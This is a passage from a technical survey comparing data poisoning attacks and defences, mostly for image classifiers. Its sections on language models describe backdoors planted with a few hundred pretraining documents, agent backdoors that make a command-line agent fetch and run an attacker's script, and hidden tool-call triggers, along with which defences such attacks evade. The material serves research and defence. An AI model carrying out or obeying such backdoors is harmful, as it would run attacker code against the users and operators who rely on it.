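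The results suggest that the Narcissus trigger mostly doesn't fool a clean network, even though its pattern pushes inputs towards a class. After one defence removed suspicious images from the training data, only 4.3% of the triggered images got the attacker's label. The poisons must therefore be responsible for most of the 91.2%.

Sleeper Agent, the hidden backdoor by Souri and colleagues that uses gradient matching, is a closer match for the benchmark's conditions. With 500 poisons, a bound of 8 and a ResNet-18, it succeeded on 37% of patched images. Targeted gradient matching succeeded on 45% of its targets under the same limits, but Sleeper Agent worked on many images that the attacker had never seen.

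Success rates don't reflect this difference in reach, because the benchmark draws one target image for each trial. A backdoor that works on thousands of images gets no more credit than an attack that works on one. Success rates also don't reflect that a backdoor requires someone to add the trigger at test time. The low scores show that two particular backdoors from 2019 fail under a tight bound, but they are weak evidence about backdoors in general.

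### Why availability attacks need another measure

Researchers measure an availability attack by how far accuracy falls, because the attack has no chosen image or label and so no obvious event to count as a success. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping with backdoors on simple classifiers. It uses ordinary test metrics for both and adds a success rate only for the backdoors.

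Scoring attacks on chosen images and availability attacks on one scale is misleading because their success is measured differently. Huang and colleagues did this when they tested MetaPoison on several goals. For attacks on chosen images, they counted the share of trials in which the target got the wrong label, while for availability attacks they used the rise in the error rate. The availability attacks looked much weaker because they scored only a few percent, but a rise of 3 percentage points on 10,000 test images means 300 additional errors.

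Ranking the attacks by how many predictions they change is also unfair. It makes a targeted attack look negligible, even though the one prediction it changes may be the only one its attacker cares about. A targeted attack with a 45% success rate changes an average of 0.45 chosen predictions per poisoned dataset. The strongest backdoor in *SAGE* changes about 8,400 of 9,000 predictions if the attacker adds the trigger to every image. Metagradient descent, which lowered a standard network's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, causes about 1,000 additional errors in 10,000 images without altering any of them at test time.

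A fall in accuracy also has to be judged against the accuracy without poisoning. A 5-point drop from 95% doubles the number of errors, but the same drop from 80% increases it by only a quarter. Researchers therefore have to train an unpoisoned network with the same recipe and report both accuracies.

The usual limits on the attacker differ too. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) allows changes of 16 levels for backdoors and 8 for availability attacks in the same experiments. Its availability attacks include error-minimising noise, which must cover nearly the whole dataset to do serious damage, while a backdoor can work with 1% of the data.

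A fair test could still use the same dataset, training recipe, budget and perturbation bound for all three kinds of attack, and report the network's accuracy on unaltered test images after each. That accuracy is the main result for an availability attack, while for the other two it is a check that the attack stays hidden. The four backdoored networks in *SAGE* passed this check easily, with accuracies between 94.5% and 95.2%.

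## Share of the data or number of samples: how much poison is needed

A fair comparison gives every attack the same poison budget, which researchers state either as a share of the training set or as a number of examples. The two are interchangeable on a single dataset, since 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set is always 500 images, but the same percentage of a larger dataset is more examples.

| Training set | 0.1% of it | 250 examples as a share |
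|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 images | 0.5% |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 1,280 images | 0.02% |
| A billion web documents | 1 million documents | 0.000025% |

If an attack always needs to poison 0.1% of the data, larger datasets are harder to attack. The attacker would need 50 images in a dataset of 50,000, but a million documents in a dataset of a billion. If the attack needs 250 examples regardless of dataset size, more data makes it easier, because the developer collects from more sources and the attacker has more places to plant those examples.

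The share of a dataset that an attacker can poison depends on how they get their data into it. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the websites behind the first 100 results. The most common site supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. They point out that an attacker who controls a tenth of one ImageNet class has only 0.01% of the dataset. But an attacker who buys expired domains can poison the same share of a dataset cheaply. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M at about $60.

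### The same share in larger datasets

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether poisoning a fixed share of the data has the same effect at different training set sizes. They poisoned 1% of the training set while enlarging it from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000. They ran each attack in its original setting, with about 50 trials per result (100 for the hidden-trigger attack).

| Poisons and training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
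|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 of 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 of 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

The attacks did not follow the same trend as the dataset grew. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to about 25%, while the clean-label backdoor had almost no effect with up to 200 poisons and then rose to 92% success. The backdoor targets networks trained from scratch, and a network trained on 500 images learns little, which may partly explain the backdoor's early failures. For Convex Polytope, a larger dataset contains more clean images that resemble the target and keep it in its own class.

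These results show that the share of poisoned data isn't a sufficient measure, but they don't show that the number of poisons is a better one. Two other experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues help compare the two measures because they used the same benchmark setting, with frozen features that the attacker knows. In one, they added poisons to a fixed set of 2,500 images. In the other, they increased the size of the dataset along with the number of poisons.

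| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 22% | 33% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

The same 100 poisons were much less effective among 10,000 images than among 2,500. With 250 poisons the drop is even steeper, although that comparison is extreme because 250 poisons make up an entire class of the smaller dataset. The share of poisoned data predicts these results fairly well for feature collision (22%, 23% and 14% at a budget of 1%), but neither the share nor the number of poisons does for Convex Polytope. In this setting, a constant number of poisons is not enough for either attack as the dataset grows.

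The strength of a set of poisons also depends on how the attacker crafts them. In MetaPoison's subsampling test on one target bird, Huang and colleagues jointly crafted 5,000 poisoned dog images and drew 500 of them. These were stronger than 500 crafted directly, although the share and count were the same. A claim that an attack needs 500 poisons is therefore incomplete without the crafting method.

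### A near-constant number of documents

The best evidence for counting poisoned samples, rather than measuring their share of the data, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing computation between model size and data, so the main datasets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

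The poisons required no surrogate model or optimisation. Each consisted of up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. This is a backdoor rather than an availability attack because the model fails only when the trigger appears, although Souly and colleagues call it denial of service.

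They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

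"Near-constant" is approximate because Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of poisoned documents. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so they could have missed an increase by a factor of up to 2.5. But the training data grew more than twentyfold, so if the attack needed a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have required more than 2,000 poisoned documents.

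In this experiment the larger datasets also went to larger models, which learn more from each example and might have made up for the dilution. The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem by keeping the model the same. In one, Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Exceeding 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the dataset. Lowering the rate 16-fold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90 in a dataset of 1,000.

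For $m$ poisons in a fine-tuning set of $N$ examples, they fitted the formula

$$\text{success rate}\approx\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{\,m}} .$$

Solving the formula for $m$ shows that the number of poisons needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $N$. Increasing $N$ from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is a poor basis for extrapolating to a billion examples.

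Backdoors are also easier to implant than to maintain. Souly and colleagues implanted a similar German backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model during pretraining, and it slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers, a stand-in for safety training, brought its success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a model straight out of pretraining rather than a finished product.

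### How far the constant depends on the backdoor

More complex behaviour can take much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as many tokens as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, and then put the models through several stages of clean post-training. When the trigger was file paths containing a company's name, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. With 0.0005% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model's success rate was above zero. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of data for every model, so they did not test whether the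 amount of poison needed varies with dataset size.

*SilentCall* (2026), which studies hidden tool calls by AI agents, varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. It counted a run as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although the amount of benign data varied only fourfold.

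Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

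They explain this with a regression model in which the tendency to use German is the sum of a weight for the number task and a weight for the name. For the poisons, the sum must be 1. Any split between the two weights achieves this, but training tends to put the weight on the task, so the backdoor does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without the name, and their sum must be 0, so the task's weight has to be 0 and the name's weight has to be 1.

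Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. A network trained on data that included these images classified other patched digits as 7 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the same digits 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%.

Extra clean data do little to weaken these attacks because the trigger is rare. Clean examples do not contain it, so they do not train the model to unlearn the link between the trigger and the attacker's behaviour. They can only help the model distinguish the trigger from other inputs.

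### A solvable theory of overall damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how performance on clean data declines as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of the training data grows. In their language models, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number. They prove that if the training loss varies smoothly with $\varepsilon$ around a well-defined optimum, the damage is generally proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so any other exponent needs a special explanation.

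Their solvable model is a form of ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). It has $P$ weights and $D$ training examples, each informative about only one randomly chosen weight. A few clean examples are far larger than the rest. The probability that an example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means more extreme examples. The trainer caps every example's influence at $\tau$. A high cap preserves the information in the large clean examples but also lets each poisoned example have more influence. The best cap balances these effects, and the remaining damage depends on the amount of data per weight.

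| Regime | Extra error on clean data, up to constants | Error with the best cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of examples per weight | $\tau^{-q}+\varepsilon\tau^2$ | $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ |
| Far more examples than weights | $(\tau^{-(q-1)}+\varepsilon\tau)^2$ | $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ |

In the first regime, most weights receive no poison, but those that do have too few clean examples to offset it. In the second, every weight receives some poison, but many clean examples dilute its effect. For $q=2$ the damage is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the first regime and to $\varepsilon$ in the second, so reducing the poisoned share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth or a hundredth, respectively. Simulations by Halder and colleagues match both exponents, but applying the model to language models requires further assumptions about how they train.

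In both regimes, the damage depends on $\varepsilon$, the poisoned share of the data. If an attacker keeps the number of poisons fixed while the dataset grows, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and so does the average damage. This is consistent with the findings of Souly and colleagues, because a backdoor barely changes performance on clean text and the theory does not cover a model's behavior after a trigger.

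The model may explain how both results can hold. If an attacker can aim poisons at a single weight to spoil it, a fixed number of poisons keeps its effect in the first regime, because the number of clean examples for that weight stays the same as the dataset grows. In the second regime, the clean examples for that weight increase with the dataset, so the number of poisons has to increase too.

### The lethal dose conjecture

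Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how many poisons are enough to defeat any learning method, including the best possible defence. Take one input $x_0$ whose most likely label is $y_0$. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner predicts $y_0$ with at least a certain constant probability. "Plausible" excludes learners that ignore the data, such as one that always answers "frog". The conjecture is that for every training set size $N$ and every plausible learner $f$, an attacker can change the clean dataset $D_N$ into $T(D_N)$ such that

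$$\Pr\big[f_{T(D_N)}(x_0)=y_0\big]\le\frac{1}{|Y|}\quad\text{while}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big|T(D_N)-D_N\big|\le\Theta\!\left(\frac1n\right)N .$$

Here $f_D$ is the classifier that $f$ learns from the data $D$, and $|Y|$ is the number of classes. The first condition means that the learner does no better than random guessing. The second limits the expected number of insertions and removals to $N/n$, up to a constant factor. Replacing an example counts as two changes. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may choose any labels.

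Suppose a learner already groups images perfectly into $k$ classes and needs only about $k$ examples to learn which label belongs to each group. An attacker who swaps the labels of two classes changes a share of the data proportional to $1/k$, and no learner can then tell which labelling is correct. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for this case, for pure memorisation of unrelated inputs, and for classes that form Gaussian clouds, but not in general.

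For a fixed task, the lethal dose is a fixed share of the dataset. If $n$ is 500, the dose is on the order of 100 changes in a dataset of 50,000 and two million in a dataset of a billion. A backdoor can still succeed with 250 documents, because the conjecture concerns the dose that defeats every possible learner, and ordinary training can fail at a much smaller one. The conjecture also implies that defences that train many models on different parts of the data and have them vote can come close to the best achievable.

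The lethal dose also differs between inputs. An image that takes many clean examples to learn has a large $n$ and therefore a small lethal dose. This is consistent with the finding that gradient matching succeeds most often on images that clean networks learn late.

Wang and colleagues also cite a proof of an attack that replaces roughly $\sqrt N$ examples. The proof applies when the attacker already has a reasonable chance of success without doing anything. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that would be about 220 examples in a dataset of 50,000 and 32,000 in a dataset of a billion, so the poisoned share shrinks as the dataset grows.

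### What carries over to the other attacks

A targeted attack has no trigger to separate its poisons from the clean data, and a larger dataset will usually contain more clean images that resemble the target and have the correct label. As the dataset grows, a fixed number of poisons should therefore be less reliable for targeted attacks than for backdoors. The results for feature collision and Convex Polytope with frozen features are consistent with this.

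For networks trained from scratch, there is only indirect evidence on whether the number of poisons or their share of the data matters. With pixel changes limited to 8 levels and a ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials with 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and in 80% with about 640 poisons among ImageNet's 1.28 million. The similar number of poisons, in a dataset about 25 times as large, is consistent with attacks needing a constant number, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The attacker could adjust many more pixels in each ImageNet image, and the poisons made up half of their class instead of a tenth. The 80% figure also comes from only ten targets.

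None of these studies trained models from scratch with a fixed number of clean-label targeted poisons while adding more clean images of the same kind. MetaPoison tested budgets from 0.01% to 1%, but its dataset always had 50,000 images, so the share and number of poisons changed together and their effects cannot be separated. A direct test would be to craft 500 poisons, train victim models from scratch with them on 50,000 images and then on several hundred thousand from the same ten classes, and compare the success rates.

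For availability attacks, the poisoned share of the data is probably a better measure than the number of poisons. The attacker has to overcome the clean examples' influence on thousands of predictions, and Lu and colleagues' bound for logistic regression is a ratio of poisoned to clean examples. A test of error-minimising noise, the method from *Unlearnable Examples*, also suggests this, since leaving a fifth of the images clean raised accuracy from 20% to 87%. However, the total number of images stayed the same in that test, so the number of poisons fell along with their share. None of these studies measured how the damage from a fixed set of availability poisons changes as clean data are added.

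## What defences stop and what that shows about the attacks

Each attack depends on a specific property of its poisons, such as lying near the target in feature space or producing gradients that push the model toward the attacker's goal. If a defence removes only that property and the attack fails, the attack probably needed it. The evidence is weaker when the defence also changes training in other ways, because poisons often fail for unrelated reasons.

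### Checking a poison's neighbours

Collision poisons have the label of one class and the features of another. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this mismatch to find them. Before the final training, their filter does the following for every training image:

1. Compute the image's features with a trained network and find the $k$ training images with the nearest features.
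2. Find the most common label among these neighbours.
3. Drop the image if its own label is different.

The defender has to make $k$ large enough. If an attacker places $n$ poisons around a target, each poison can have up to $n-1$ others as neighbours, all with the same label. When $k$ exceeds $2n$, the poisons can't form a majority, and clean images from the target's class should outvote them. The defender doesn't know $n$, but can choose a high $k$. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the number of images in a class, because higher values start to remove clean images.

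In tests on 16 sets of 50 feature collision poisons, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. In 102 Convex Polytope attacks, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. Every attack failed. These results are strong evidence that both methods work the way their inventors say, by placing poisons among images of the target's class.

A control in the same experiment shows how fragile these attacks can be. Deleting a random 10% of the fine-tuning images stopped a third of the Convex Polytope attacks, all of which had worked without a defence. Each attack had only five poisons, so random deletion had a 41% chance of removing at least one. A more elaborate outlier detector did no better than random deletion.

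Deep k-NN did worse against a larger attack. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested it against Bullseye Polytope with 500 poisons, a bound of 16 levels and frozen features. Although the defender knew the number of poisons, deep k-NN only reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 75%. Two other filters, which look for unusual groups or directions in feature space instead of comparing neighbours' labels, stopped the attack completely. One likely reason deep k-NN did worse is that 500 poisons crowded around one image are mostly each other's neighbours.

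### Poisons that do not collide

Deep k-NN should miss the poisons made by MetaPoison and gradient matching, because neither attack requires a poison's final features to match the target's. Training the filtering network from scratch on the poisoned data also helps to hide the poisons, because the network learns to assign them to their labelled class. The network may assign the target to that class too, but the filter checks only the training set, which doesn't include the target.

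Huang and colleagues only predicted this for MetaPoison, and the later tests of Deep k-NN by Geiping and colleagues, by Yang and colleagues and in *SAGE* did not include that attack.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching to poison 2,000 of the 5,000 images in a class, then removed the 500 images that looked most unusual in feature space. These included 248 poisons, compared with the 200 expected from random removal. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tested Deep k-NN against 100 gradient matching attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 25% to 21%, which is less than the standard error of the difference.

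*SAGE* seems to contradict this. Deep k-NN found only 19 of 500 gradient matching poisons on average at a bound of 8 levels, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. But the victim models' accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, and removing about 205 of 50,000 images can't plausibly explain that drop. The defended networks probably trained differently from the undefended ones, which may have weakened the attack too. Every defence in that part of the paper shows a similar loss of accuracy, so its from-scratch results probably overstate how well they all work.

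### Noise in the gradients

Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum. This should also limit a poison's influence, whatever the poison looks like.

Noise that hides the poisons' gradients greatly reduces accuracy, because it also hides what the network could learn from clean images. In *Witches' Brew*, lowering gradient matching's success below 15% on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy by more than 20 points. Yang and colleagues found a smaller but still large drop at a bound of 8 levels, where success fell from 45% to 2% and accuracy from 95% to 81%.

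*Witches' Brew* tested only a partial form of differential privacy. To save computation, Geiping and colleagues limited the length of each batch's gradient instead of each example's. A poison could therefore still dominate its batch, so the test mainly measures the effect of noise. They also describe a simple way for an attacker who knows the noise level to counter the defence, which is to add similar noise while crafting the poisons.

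Adding noise does little to stop attacks that combine many poisons against a frozen network. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, the Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded in 85% of trials when there was enough noise to cut accuracy from 92% to 70%. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that targeted attacks need more poisons to succeed against DP-SGD, but that DP-SGD is relatively ineffective against one strong availability attack.

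### Training on self-made poisons

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* adapts adversarial training, a defence against altered test inputs, to poisoning. The defender randomly splits each batch into pretend poisons and pretend targets. The defender then runs five steps of an attack such as gradient matching, altering the pretend poisons so that they push the current network towards mislabelling the targets. The network trains on both groups with their original labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite such poisons.

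The table shows the results when three quarters of each batch served as poisons. In the last column, the defender trained against gradient matching, whichever attack was used.

| Attack | Victim's training | No defence | Trained against the same attack | Trained against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
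| Bullseye Polytope | All layers fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 56% | 25% | 3% |

Most rows are based on 20 trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 17% where the result is 0%. MetaPoison's 10% is one success in ten trials. Against gradient matching, the defence lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and raised training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours.

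Training against gradient matching also helped against attacks built on quite different objectives. This may mean these attacks all exploit a similar weakness, but the defence could also make networks generally less sensitive to small pixel changes.

The feature-space plots for Bullseye Polytope support a more specific explanation. An undefended network classifies the poisons near the target by their own label and gives the target that label too. The defended network instead gives the poisons closest to the target the target's correct label, as if they were mislabelled images of its class. These poisons end up on the target's side of the decision boundary instead of pulling it across.

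Geiping and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence. The best response they found was to train the surrogate model with the same defence, and they did this where possible. But they used ready-made MetaPoison poisons, which were not adapted to the defence.

Against visible triggers, the defence works only if the training patches resemble the trigger. Geiping and colleagues put a small patch on 5% of the training images. Training with random noise patches cut the success rate of a noisy trigger from 70% to 30%, but that of a logo only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other photographs lowered both rates to about 26%. Deep k-NN had no clear effect on either trigger.

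### Dropping images with isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues argue that most gradient matching poisons have no effect. They looked for the smallest set of poisons responsible for an attack's success, and found that only about 8% of 500 poisons were effective in from-scratch training, compared with about 90% in transfer learning with Bullseye Polytope. Their explanation is that a from-scratch poison has to match a gradient with very many components, and few base images can be altered to do this within the perturbation bound.

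An effective poison's gradient moves away from its own class during training. Each one starts from a different photograph, so the effective poisons' gradients also differ from each other. Their defence, EPIC, looks for such isolated examples:

1. Train normally for a few epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative images whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the other images. The sets contain 10% to 30% of the data.
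3. Assign every image to the representative with the nearest gradient.
4. Drop representatives that represent only themselves, continue training, and repeat every few epochs.

To save computation, EPIC compares only the gradients with respect to the last layer's input.

In 200-epoch training, EPIC lowered gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 1% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%. Against Sleeper Agent, a hidden backdoor attack, it lowered the success rate from 79% to 12% and accuracy from 94% to 88%. The next table compares several defences against gradient matching in a 40-epoch run.

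| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 minutes |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 2 h 25 min |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 70.3% | 16 minutes |
| Self-made poisons, half of each batch | 1% | 90.7% | 2 h 2 min |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 minutes |

Short training runs make defences look better because the undefended attack is weaker. The same poisons succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200.

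The retest in *SAGE* complicates this explanation, because EPIC removed about 19,400 of the 50,000 images but only 58 of the 500 poisons. Deleting that many images at random would have removed about 194 poisons. The theory could still hold if the 58 included the effective poisons, which would number about 40 (8% of 500), since the ineffective ones are supposed to cluster and stay. *SAGE* did not check whether they did. Gradient matching on ImageNet also still worked after a random half of the data was removed, so a successful attack evidently doesn't need every one of a few particular poisons.

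Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might defeat EPIC by choosing base images whose poisons have similar gradients, but they did not test this. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) does optimise the base images, though for a different reason. It uses an image generator to create pictures that look like normal members of a class but are already close to being good poisons, then applies gradient matching or Sleeper Agent to them. The resulting attacks got past all seven defences tested, and a study with human participants confirmed that the labels still fitted the images. Results against attacks that use ordinary base images are therefore a poor guide to what a defence can stop.

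### Denoising the images

If poisons depend on exact pixel patterns, blurring those patterns should stop them working. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add random noise to every training image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy pictures. The restored picture keeps the object but loses much of the attacker's pattern. In one transfer test, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 4%, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Across seven attacks, success rates fell to between 0% and 16%, with the higher rates occurring when models were trained from scratch. *ECLIPSE* (2024) uses diffusion models in a similar way against unlearnable examples.

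The method also gives a certificate, a proof that changes to the training images below a certain size cannot alter a prediction. The defender trains many models, each with fresh noise, and takes a vote. The proof holds if a large majority agree. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models for this in 1.7 GPU-days, at 15 seconds per model.

The certificate covers much smaller attacks than those in the experiments. At the highest noise level tested, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models would certify a total change of only about 3, measured as the Euclidean distance between the clean and poisoned datasets. If 500 poisons use the full bound of 8 levels, their total change is about 39 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The proof therefore does not guarantee the low success rates seen in the experiments.

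### Five models that vote

One reviewer of the MetaPoison paper proposed a simpler defence for cases where the attack succeeds less than half the time: train several models and let them vote. Suppose each of five models gives the target the attacker's label with probability $p$, independently of the others. The attacker wins a majority with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5 .$$

MetaPoison succeeded roughly 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML and 72% of the time on ResNet20. If five models voted by majority and the attack fooled each one independently, the 15% rate would fall to 2.7%, but the 72% rate would rise to 86%, so voting would help the attacker there.

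But these percentages are averages over targets, and voting cannot protect a target that nearly every model gets wrong. The table shows how much this matters in two invented cases.

| Average success on one model | How the targets differ | Success against five voting models |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | All the same | 2.7% |
| 15% | 90% on a tenth of targets, 6.7% on the rest | 10% |
| 72% | All the same | 86% |
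| 72% | 95% on three fifths of targets, 37.5% on the rest | 71% |

Voting removes random variation between training runs but not the differences between targets. Gradient matching works on every victim for many targets and on few victims for others, so the unequal rows are probably more realistic. Voting helps an attacker who can choose an easy target.

Using different architectures should help more. In the benchmark test of gradient matching, poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 45%, 36% and 8% of the time on three architectures. If the outcomes were independent, these poisons would succeed against a vote among the three about 20% of the time. But poisons made on a mixture of all three would succeed against the vote 36% of the time, so an attacker who knows the candidate architectures can undo much of the benefit.

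### A vote with a guarantee

The five models above all train on the same poisons, whereas *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains each model on different data. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ separate parts, based only on the example itself. The defender trains one model on each part and takes the most common prediction. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one model's prediction.

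Suppose 50 models vote on an image, with 30 for "frog", 18 for "ship" and 2 for other classes. Each poisoned example added to the training data can turn at most one "frog" vote into a "ship" vote. Five added examples cannot change the prediction, because "frog" would still lead by at least 25 to 23, but six could tie the vote. Altering an existing image counts as removing one example and adding another, possibly in different parts of the training data, so the guarantee covers only two altered images.

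The guarantee holds for any poisons, including mislabelled ones and those from attacks nobody has invented yet. But it ensures only that poisoning did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong. It also applies to one test input at a time, and images with a narrow vote may have no protection.

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine added poisons on CIFAR-10, and against over 500 on the simpler MNIST digits. Nine poisons are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set and far fewer than the 500 used in most attack experiments. Splitting the training set into more parts gives more votes but leaves each model with less data. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model would train on only 200 images and classify poorly. If the lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues is true, better guarantees would have to come mainly from individual models that need less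 data.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates a range for each weight instead of using a vote. The weight must fall within that range after training, whatever an attacker does within set limits. If every combination of weights in these ranges gives the same prediction, no attack within those limits can change it.

### Cleaning data with a few known poisons

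*SAGE* (October 2026) assumes that an expert has already examined a few training images and found some poisons among them. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the defender has only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each class and two poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, measures how similar every other image is to these. If $s_j$ is the similarity to verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, the suspicion score is

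$$\hat g=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}} .$$

The defender removes images that score at least 0.5. The number $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count toward the score. With $\tau=13$, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two poisons and 0.5 to each of the 20 clean images scores 0.95, while an image equally similar to all 22 scores 0.09.

The researchers tested targeted and backdoor attacks, all clean-label, but no availability attacks. Against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. Success fell to 5% or less. On TinyImageNet it found only about half of the Bullseye Polytope poisons, and success fell from 30% to 10%. Backdoors were harder to stop:

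| Backdoor on CIFAR-10 | Success before cleaning | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked Oddities, Blended trigger | 94% | 46% |

Accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Narcissus and by at most 0.5 for the others. Another defence, FLARE, stopped more of the Wicked Oddities attacks but left networks with only 46% to 55% accuracy.

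The detection counts don't depend on how the victims trained, so they are more reliable than the from-scratch success rates. An outlier filter could barely distinguish gradient matching's poisons from clean images, but *SAGE* found 482 of 500 at a bound of 8 levels. The poisons evidently share a pattern that a defender can recognise from two examples, even with a network that never trained on the attacked dataset.

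Finding those first two examples may be the hardest part. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. An attacker could also make the poisons less alike, though this would weaken them somewhat. *SAGE* names this as the most basic threat to its method but does not test it or any other adaptive attack.

### Removing poisons after training

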